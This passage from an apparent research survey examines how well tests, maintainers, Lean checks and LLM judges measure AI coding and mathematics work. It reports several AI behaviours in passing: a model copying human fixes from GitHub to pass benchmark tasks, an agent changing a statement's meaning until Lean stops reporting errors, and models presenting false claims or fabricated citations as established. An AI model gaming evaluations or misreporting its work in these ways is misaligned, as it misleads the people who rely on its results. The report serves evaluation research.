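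The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest's larger gap reflects higher project standards or a stricter maintainer.

### Reasons for rejection and the trend over time

Maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests instead had poor quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the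 Claude models.

A clumsy patch can still do what the issue asks, so a rejection for quality does not show that the tests were wrong about correctness. METR's gap therefore measures how far test scores overstate mergeable work, and it includes correct patches rejected for quality as well as incorrect patches that passed the tests.

The adjusted maintainer score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which would mean the gap is widening. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. Within scikit-learn, the maintainers' score rose faster than the test score. METR calls the evidence on the trend weak, which seems right because the trend is fitted to five models.

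METR also gives reasons not to treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. The maintainers reviewed the code without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, and the issues were old. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. Nobody has repeated the study with the several generations of models released since.

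In an earlier, smaller study by METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of those four. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

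Maintainers also make mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes by coding agents that maintainers had merged to make software faster. Nine of them brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Maintainers can spot clumsy code by reading a patch, but measuring its speed requires running the program.

### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the passing patches of three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human fix changed. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

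They then had a language model write further tests to find where each passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch, and found a difference for 29.6% of them. Because a difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Counting only the definite errors, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, depending on the 51 undecided cases. Those cases also show that an expert with the issue, the code and both patches often can't tell whether a patch is correct, because the issue isn't detailed enough.

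In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 made deliberately faulty versions of the gold patch that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading systems (19.8%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place.

Stricter tests risk rejecting correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and had to correct those for 53 of the 500 tasks because they required details specific to the gold patch. Leaving out those 53 tasks lowers the rejections to 1,683 (15.2%). Some of the remaining tests are debatable too. In their leading example, the issue asks for a change in how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The new test supplies a password that is not text, which the issue doesn't mention according to Yu and colleagues' summary,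 and 25 patches fail it.

If 11% to 20% of passing patches are incorrect, wrong code accounts for less than half of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected beyond the human baseline. The comparison is rough because the samples and models differ, but it suggests that most of these extra rejections were about quality.

### Right patches that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

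The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for something the issue had not asked for. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request for diagrams of a program to include the types written in its code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the issue. A correct patch that gives the function another name fails as soon as the tests load.

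The tests for one SymPy task are too broad. The original pull request fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three. The model receives the description of only one, so a model that fixes that issue properly still fails.

Flaws like these can also reward a model for having seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. For much the same reason, wrong gold queries favour systems that have learned the annotators' habits.

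OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of larger changes in several programming languages. Each Pro task adds a list of requirements to the issue, partly to specify what the tests check for.

The recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews overlapped in 74% of the categories that the agents had assigned.

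The engineers sensibly formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis, but the filter had flagged every task they saw, which may have inclined them to find fault. The audit could also have missed broken tasks, because neither review covered the 445 that the filter had not flagged. Outsiders can't check either point because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published no labels for individual tasks in either audit.

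The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. An independent audit had already found this to be Pro's most common fault. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, covers 100 randomly chosen tasks and also describes a test that requires the wrong answer. The test checks whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects the answer "false". The project had a bug at the time, which its developers later fixed, but the benchmark kept the original test.

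### Why METR and OpenAI found such different rates

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so it checked how often the tests reject good patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and accepted a patch for only one issue (3.7%). This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because the two studies looked at different tasks and asked different questions.

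OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing. Such tasks, like the Spider questions that two good systems both failed, are more likely than others to have a flawed check. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) measured how concentrated overly strict tests are. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every task's description and tests and rated how far the tests went beyond the description. A task counted as too strict only if both judges said so. On tasks that people had already labelled, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

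The judges marked 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) as too strict. The share was 5% among tasks that at least 90% of the 30 leading systems solved, and 85% among tasks that none of them solved.

The older models METR tested also failed many tasks without strict tests. The leading systems in Aggarwal and Hu's study solved an average of 31% of the tasks with strict tests and 88% of the rest. At those rates, a system fails about 81 strict tasks and 46 others, so strict tasks make up nearly two thirds of its failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only 30 of METR's 95 issues. If 23% of those issues had strict tests, the strict ones could account for at most about a third of its failures.

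The questions also differed, since OpenAI's engineers considered whether a correct patch could fail the tests, whereas METR's maintainers decided whether a particular failing patch was good enough to merge. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. The maintainers rejected most of the AI patches that had passed the tests, often for poor quality, so they would presumably have rejected many correct ones that had failed. METR also took the 31 patches from a pilot and a later check rather than choosing them at random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

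| Audit | Tasks examined | Found flawed | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 Verified tasks | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 Pro tasks picked out by a filter | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 public Pro tasks | 258 | 35% |

Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the strict tasks without seeing any of the patches, then reran 2,186 real patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% now passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fair, so the researchers also had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had marked as strict. There, 29% of the failed patches passed, and the few they inspected were mostly incomplete fixes.

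Some of the 61% must also be wrong patches, and the model that loosened the tests was one of the two judges, so Aggarwal and Hu treat the gain of 33 to 60 tasks per leading system as an upper limit. That gain is at most 7 to 12 percentage points, while the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. As with database queries, the two kinds of error partly cancel out in a system's total score.

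### What the human screening caught and missed

METR had assumed that wrong rejections were rare partly because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for them. The screening was thorough compared with most benchmarks. OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python, gave them an entry test, and had three of them independently rate each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale.

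This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers marked 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for unclear issues. One scikit-learn task with unfair tests required the exact wording of a warning, which the original programmers had settled on in a discussion the model could not read.

The tasks that passed screening still included the 82 that the later audit found flawed. To spot an unfair test, a reviewer has to imagine a correct patch that would fail it, which is hard without seeing many attempts. By 2026, strong models had made those attempts. Brand and Denain (2025) had begun to examine failed attempts in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, where they checked 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading systems had all failed and found 14 invalid. From this they estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed, partly because they trusted the screening for tasks that the systems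 had solved.

A careful reader could have noticed in 2024 that the pylint tests import a function the issue never names, so a lack of attempts does not explain every miss. The developers were not necessarily familiar with the projects, and tasks rated 1, for a minor problem, were kept.

The screening was not designed to catch tests that are too lenient. Neither of its two ratings covered whether a wrong patch could pass, and developers could mention this only in a free-text box for other major problems. The errors that Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found were therefore mostly outside the screening's scope, as was code quality.

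### Experts who repair the tasks

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, responded to the criticism with a repaired version, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). In the final audit, AI agents reported problems in 200 of the 731 tasks. A team of 23 engineers then checked every reported problem, which took 404 hours, or about two hours per task, and found that the reports were wrong for 45 of the 200 tasks.

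They corrected a task's instructions if these left out something the tests required. In one task, the instructions said to fall back on the name of an application's folder, and two AI systems reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", so the repaired instructions say to remove the ".app" ending. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. They accepted the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much stronger check than asking reviewers whether the instructions look clear, because a missing requirement is likely to make the second engineer fail.

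Altogether, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30% because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that run the tests. The more relevant count is the 141 tasks whose tests required something the instructions never stated. They also removed 33 tasks because the tests checked too little, and did not try to write better tests for them.

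Their best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. In July, OpenAI put the best score on the original set at 80.3%. Flawed tasks explain some of that difference, but the models are also newer and the instructions more explicit. The engineers also chose which tasks to examine partly based on the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which may slightly favour those models.

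Another repair, blocking access to human fixes on GitHub, lowered scores. One leading model had copied the human fix on 351 tasks that it passed, and it passed only 237 of those tasks without access. A copied fix is correct, so neither tests nor maintainers could have caught this from the patch. Evaluators have to control what the model can access while it works.

Instead of repairing old tests, experts can write new ones. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, had practising engineers write 100 change requests, each with a solution and its own grader. The grader gives partial credit but also sets conditions that every patch must meet, based on what a maintainer would refuse to merge. For nearly half of the tasks, the engineers also supplied sample patches. Some were correct but different from the engineers' solution, and others were lazy or designed to cheat. The grader had to classify these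 patches correctly before release, which tested it for both false accepts and false rejects.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so these scores don't show how often the models succeed at ordinary work. The graders have also been tested only on sample patches that their authors thought of. A new model may write a correct patch that no author expected, and a person will then have to read it.

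## Mathematical statements translated into Lean

Lean checks every step of a proof, whereas a code change can pass its tests and still fail on inputs that nobody tried. But Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one that someone wanted to prove. This matters more now that models translate ordinary mathematical text into formal theorems themselves, a task called autoformalization. They often translate only the statement and put `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, after it.

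### What compilation certifies

When Lean compiles a statement, it confirms that every symbol exists and that the parts fit together. When it compiles a proof, it confirms that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, the conditions the theorem assumes. Neither check compares the Lean statement with the text it came from.

Suppose a textbook states that ab/a = b for real numbers a and b, provided that a is not zero. Both of these translations compile:

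```
theorem cancel_1 (a b : ℝ) (h : a ≠ 0) : a * b / a = b := by sorry
theorem cancel_2 (a b : ℝ) : a * b / a = b := by sorry
```

The second statement omits the hypothesis that a is not zero, which makes it false. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, defines division by zero as zero, so if a is 0 and b is 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar, real case. The source states that a matrix group, a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. A model's translation left out the assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets all the translation's conditions but does not contain the identity. Three people who compared the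 translation with the source scored it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

Someone who tries to prove a false statement like this will eventually notice the problem. Contradictory hypotheses are more dangerous, because they make a statement easy to prove. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros in order of absolute value, but the translation assumed that their real parts increase. No list of all the zeros can satisfy that assumption, so the hypotheses are contradictory and any conclusion follows from them. The proof compiled, and every LLM judge Mei and Douglas tried accepted the statement as faithful.

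### Proving that two statements are equivalent

If someone has written a trusted formal statement, a program can compare the model's version with it. Comparing the text works poorly because correct translations differ in variable names, hypothesis order and the definitions they use. BEq instead counts two statements as equivalent when it can prove each from the other.

Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *SemantEq*. BEq assumes that the gold reference is true and searches for a proof of the model's statement, then repeats the search in the other direction. Each search begins with a Lean command that looks for an existing theorem to finish the proof in one step. If that fails, a language model tries to write a proof using only eleven permitted commands. BEq+, a later version, replaces the language model with fixed strategies. In the example above, BEq should reject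 the second translation, because the true statement does not imply the false one.

BEq restricts the proofs because an unrestricted prover would count any two true statements it can prove as equivalent. For example, Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational, so a prover can "derive" either fact from the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. BEq and BEq+ check whether the name of the assumed statement appears in the proof, but a proof can mention a statement without needing it. Li and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of non-equivalent statements that were easy to prove separately, and BEq+ accepted 44 of the pairs as equivalent.

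Such pairs are rarer in practice. On 1,303 pairs from a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, BEq+ accepted 238, of which 10 were not equivalent according to Li and colleagues' labels. Its larger weakness was missing 141 of the 369 equivalent pairs. When the search fails, the statements may be different, or they may be equivalent by a proof that the program did not find.

Li and colleagues' program permits only steps that rephrase or weaken a statement, and it accepted none of the non-equivalent pairs. On a larger set of 407 equivalent pairs it accepted 266, and 8.9 times as much processor time added at most three more. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote proofs for the same pairs, and a second program checked that each step was of a permitted kind. This combination accepted 330 pairs, including 75 that the first program never proved.

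Under two of the four prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs compiled in both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. The second program, which checks the proof steps, rejected all of these proofs. A two-way proof alone therefore becomes a worse test of equivalence as provers improve.

Li and colleagues also changed 102 of the benchmark's human labels, all from equivalent to non-equivalent. People rechecked 88 of these pairs because Li and colleagues' programs had not accepted them. Removing a program's misses from the equivalent pairs necessarily raises its recall, which rose from 51.4% to 65.6% even though the program accepted no new pairs. The new labels may still be right, and BEq+ improved by a similar amount. The original annotators judged whether each statement matched the natural-language text, whereas Li and colleagues judged whether it matched the gold reference, so a good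 translation could be labelled non-equivalent if the reference was faulty.

### Errors in human-written statements

Errors in reference statements are common. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts check the formal statements in two standard benchmarks, miniF2F (school competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises). The experts found errors in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet.

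The six annotators were senior PhD students who did research with Lean. Two of them independently compared each formal statement with the original problem and explained in writing any fault they found. A third, more senior annotator read their comments and made the final decision. In one ProofNet exercise, the constant √11 in a polynomial had become 11, and "degree at most 80" had become "degree below 80".

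Some of the miniF2F errors are less serious. Many competition problems ask for a number, but a theorem has to state one, so the formal version often includes the answer. Chen and colleagues counted a statement as wrong if it gave an answer that the original problem did not. Giving the answer changes the task, since finding it may be the hard part, but the mathematics can still be correct. They do not report how many errors were of this kind.

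Other counts are higher. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, report that the formal and ordinary-language statements differ for about half of miniF2F. A separate audit, whose verdicts Mei and Douglas used as labels, found 204 of ProofNet's 371 statements unfaithful. As with database queries, the error rate depends on what the reviewers count as an error.

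Researchers were still finding new errors in miniF2F in 2025, four years after its release. Yousefzadeh and Cao think benchmark makers should have to supply a proof of every statement. They estimate that one person who knows Lean could have proved all of miniF2F in several months. Writing those proofs would have exposed the unprovable statements, but not the ones with contradictory hypotheses. They describe a paper that presented a model's proof of an Olympiad problem as an achievement. The formal statement included a false hypothesis, and the proof worked by deriving a contradiction from it.

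### Judging statements without a reference

Most mathematics has no formal version to compare a translation with, so Zhang and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need one. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, algebra and topology. Under their rule, a translation passes if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10 for having the same meaning as the source.

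They applied the rule to eight systems. The best was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could get a draft from a specialised model, search Mathlib and the web, compile its work and read the error messages. Of its translations, 198 compiled (87.2%) but only 131 passed the rule (57.7%). The other seven systems had one attempt and no tools, and between 4.6% and 27.3% of their translations passed.

Reviewers checked the rule's verdicts. One expert read a random sample of the agent's accepted translations. Three others read all 67 of its translations that compiled but failed. They also reviewed the output of Aristotle, a separate system from the company Harmonic, on a random sample of the statements. These three did not see the judges' scores and decided each case by majority vote.

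| System | Result under the rule | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | Accepted | 67 of 70 (96%) |
| GPT-5.2 agent | Compiled but rejected | 54 of 67 (81%) |
| Aristotle | Accepted | 44 of 46 (96%) |
| Aristotle | Compiled but rejected | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Aristotle | Did not compile | 6 of 6 (wrong by definition) |

The rule agreed with the reviewers on 54 of Aristotle's 59 translations (91.5%). Its rejections were less reliable than its acceptances. For example, Gemini gave 5 out of 10 to a translation of a theorem about contractible spaces that every reviewer accepted. If the audit's rates also hold for the agent, about 138 of its translations (61%) were right, slightly more than the rule accepted.

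The 91.5% agreement with reviewers overstates how much the two judges contributed. Reviewers accepted 47 of the 53 Aristotle translations that compiled, so accepting every translation that compiled and rejecting the rest would have agreed with them on 53 of the 59. The judges raised that by only one. They were far more useful on the agent's output, where compilation alone would have accepted 54 translations that the reviewers rejected.

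Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of Aristotle's translations. One dispute concerned the claim that a certain map is an injective homomorphism. The translation stated only that the map is injective, because Lean's definition of the map already makes it a homomorphism. Both judges gave it 10, while the reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6. The reviewers disagreed about whether a translation has to state what a definition already guarantees, which Lean cannot determine.

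Two of the three reviewers co-wrote the paper. They agreed with the rule on 88.1% and 94.6% of the Aristotle translations, while the third, an outsider, agreed on only 74.1%. The outsider was not necessarily less careful, and gave a low score to one translation that both authors accepted but a later check in Lean showed to be wrong. A majority of outsiders might have given a lower figure than 91.5%.

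In all, the majority accepted at least three translations that later checks in Lean showed to be wrong. One of them left out the hypothesis that a is at most b, without which the theorem is false.

### How compiler feedback affects the agent

Much of the difference between the agent's 87.2% and 57.7% comes from its tools. Zhang and colleagues ran it with every combination of the three tools. With none, 54 translations compiled and the rule accepted 45 of them, so a translation that compiled was usually right. When its only tool let it compile its work and read the errors, 203 compiled and the rule accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed the rule rose from 9 to 76.

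An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop can remove an error by changing the meaning of the statement. This agent was instructed to preserve the meaning, but the program running it stopped it as soon as a translation compiled. When the agent had compiler feedback, the rule accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 or more.

Compile rates can also rank systems in the wrong order. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on theorems, examples and exercises from graduate textbooks. Kimina 7B's translations compiled most often (27.3%), but an LLM judge accepted only 8.4% of those that compiled, so only 2.3% of all its translations counted as correct. ReForm 8B, which Chen and colleagues trained to criticise and revise its own translations, had the highest share correct (9.8%), although only 19.0% of its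 translations compiled.

### When the systems outgrow the judge

Most of the agent's rejected translations were wrong, so a developer could learn a lot by reading them. Zhang and colleagues found that this no longer holds for newer models. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same statements, with one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge because Gemini was unavailable. Using GPT-5.2 alone would have changed the earlier systems' totals by at most three statements each.

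| System | Compiled (of 227) | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Real translation errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 49 | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

Human reviewers supplied the last figure for the agent, and language models supplied the others. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, classified each rejected translation, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the classification. On 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled, this procedure found 47 of the 57 errors.

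The review found that only 4 of the 54 rejections of the newer models' work were due to translation errors. It attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to faults in the textbook statement, and 7 to both. For example, one textbook exercise requires the wrong one of two spaces to be Hausdorff. Both newer models copied the mistake and wrote essentially the same statement, but GPT-5.2 gave one a score of 4 and the other a 10.

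GPT-5.2 had not become a worse judge. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, it wrongly rejected about 8% of the agent's compiled translations and about 8% of each newer model's, leaving aside faulty textbook statements. What changed was the number of real errors left to find. Let e be the share of a system's translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong translations that the judge accepts, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then:

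e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

The table applies this formula to 1,000 compiled translations from each of two invented systems, with m and f both 10%.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations | 300 | 10 |
| Wrong translations rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Right translations rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |
| Share accepted by the judge | 66.0% | 89.2% |
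| Share actually right | 70% | 99% |

The judge still ranks the two systems correctly, provided it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on both. But it understates the stronger system's accuracy by almost ten points, and even a perfect system would score only 90%. Someone who reads the stronger system's rejected translations to find its weaknesses will mostly be reading correct ones. Developers who use such a judge to train a model will also penalise correct translations.

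Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce GPT-5.2's false rejections. GPT-5.2 graded each rejected translation five more times, but 37 of the 50 that the review had cleared stayed rejected, so most of the mistakes were not random. Rejecting only the translations that both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected raised the share of rejections that were real errors from 7% to 12%. Giving GPT-5.2 the relevant Mathlib definitions made almost no difference.

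The models that reviewed the rejections might have been too lenient, especially since Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work. Lean provides evidence that does not depend on their judgement. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had rejected one newer model's translation but accepted essentially the same statement from the other newer model. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of these cases.

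The review may have missed some errors. Zhang and colleagues estimate at most one or two, assuming that it caught the newer models' errors as reliably as the older systems'. A similar assumption had just proved wrong for the judge. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' overall error rates are unknown. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements in training.

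### Judges that accept too much

Other judges make the opposite mistake and accept incorrect translations. The Herald paper reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F for its model, which translates mathematics into Lean. The accuracy was measured by back-translation, in which a second model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language and a third compares the result with the original problem. Yousefzadeh and Cao repeated the procedure and also got 97%, but when they checked the translations by hand, only 67% were correct.

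They don't report how many people did the checking or how they treated borderline cases, and miniF2F's discrepancies could complicate any comparison. But small differences of opinion are unlikely to explain 30 points. Back-translation can hide an error if the second model writes what a mathematician would normally mean instead of exactly what the Lean code means. Mei and Douglas remove the comments from the code before this step so the model has to work from the code itself, but their check still accepted the impossible theorem about the Fresnel integral.

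Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on 859 statements from miniF2F and ProofNet that their experts had labelled. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. It recognised 96.9% of the correct statements, but about one in six of the statements it accepted was wrong. GPT-5 was slightly less accurate (82.5%) but stricter, and about one in nine of the statements it accepted was wrong. The better choice depends on whether someone will check the accepted statements again.

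A judge that works on these benchmarks can fail on harder mathematics. Patel and colleagues labelled 200 translations of graduate-level theorems and definitions and tested CriticLean, a model trained to judge translations. Its larger version was right 82.6% of the time on Chen and colleagues' set but 75% of the time on graduate-level theorems. The smaller version fell from 81.7% to 56%, which is not far above chance because Patel and colleagues had balanced right and wrong translations in their set. GPT-5.2 reached 80% on the theorems, using a prompt written for it with examples from the same collection. Patel and colleagues still used the larger CriticLean for their main results because it is open and cheaper, so their 9.8% for ReForm 8B is a rough estimate.

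### Checks that use numbers and proofs

A program can easily find some errors that a judge misses. Mei and Douglas added two automatic checks while translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The numerical check converts a Lean statement into ordinary calculations and tests it on sample values. The vacuity check replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

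The numerical check found a false statement in an earlier, 400-item version of the *Beyond Compilation* data. The statement was that a single constant C limits the error in an approximation for every number of terms m and every z of size at most 1. If the function is eᶻ and m is 1, this becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for any C once z is close enough to zero. The Lean version translated the incorrect source faithfully, and all the LLM judges accepted it.

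In the same data, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled "correct", and expert review found a real defect in every one, mostly in the source. This check works only where there is something to calculate, and it may miss an error that affects only a few values. The vacuity check flags the Fresnel theorem, but Mei and Douglas designed it after finding that error in a review of the proof, so this case is little evidence of what else it would catch.

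These checks, combined with LLM judges, let through fewer wrong statements than any other method that Mei and Douglas tried. On 471 statements from their own project, 4.8% of the accepted statements were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 alone. However, the combination rejected a statement if any one check flagged it, and it also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5. Mei and Douglas also chose the statements themselves, and some of the wrong ones were deliberate alterations based on errors their project had already run into.

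Experts have to review many false alarms. Mei and Douglas applied the checks to 617 statements from six research-level projects. The checks flagged 373 statements, of which experts confirmed defects in 205 and dismissed 149 as false alarms. The language models found almost all the confirmed defects by reading the statements, since few statements were suitable for numerical testing.

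## Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language

Lean can check every step of a proof because someone has written every step in its language. But most proofs, whether by people or by models, are written in prose mixed with formulas. Such a proof has a logical structure but no fixed form that a program can test. It skips steps that the reader should be able to fill in and cites earlier theorems by name, so somebody has to read it to find out whether each step follows.

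Machine-checked proofs mostly avoid this problem. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, and that several proof checkers accepted it within a day, with no need for a journal to referee it. Expert reading is still the standard for proofs written in prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a set of attempts at ten research problems, warns that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

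### Why final answers and reference proofs are not enough

Some problems have a short final answer that is easy to check. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check 800 model answers to competition problems against the reference answers. Gemini's verdicts matched the human graders' in 98.9% of cases.

But a right answer can rest on a wrong argument. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, although the method is nonsense. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians, many of which come with follow-up questions that have short answers. On the 40 problems where the comparison was possible, the correlation between a model's score on the short answers and the expert's grade for its proof was only 0.51. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 75% on the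 short answers, but the experts' grades imply that it fully solved only about 49% of the problems. (The second figure covers a somewhat larger set.)

Comparing a proof with a reference proof does not work, because a theorem can have many proofs. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research results. On three of the problems, systems found arguments that differed from the human one, and one of these, about a differential equation with random noise, impressed the referees. A wrong proof can also be almost identical to the reference. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made faulty test proofs by inserting small errors into correct ones.

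The errors in model-written proofs are also hard to see. Schmitt and colleagues found that a model typically makes the problem much easier with a single simplifying assumption or false claim, which it confidently presents as a well-known result. Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, so a reader comparing their proofs might have taken the agreement as confirmation. The referees in Abouzaid and colleagues' study often found proofs that worked out routine steps meticulously but passed over the hardest step as "standard arguments", or supported it by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

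### How far experts agree

In IMProofBench, the mathematician who wrote a problem also grades the models' proofs, without knowing which model wrote which. Grades run from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). The grader also answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the proof contains a logical error. To test how reliable the grading is, several people independently graded the answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of grades.

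Two graders gave the same progress grade in 56.2% of cases and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. Cohen's kappa was 0.40. Their agreement on the yes-or-no questions varied widely.

| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% |
| Useful progress | 75.9% |
| Invented facts or sources | 74.4% |
| Misunderstood concepts | 74.0% |
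| Mistakes in arithmetic or algebra | 70.4% |
| Creative insight | 68.9% |
| Faulty logic | 66.7% |

The 66.7% agreement on logic is weaker than it looks, because two graders who each reported a logical error in 40% of proofs at random would agree 52% of the time. The experts agreed most on the end result, which a program can often check, and least on whether the reasoning was valid, which is the main thing experts are needed to judge.

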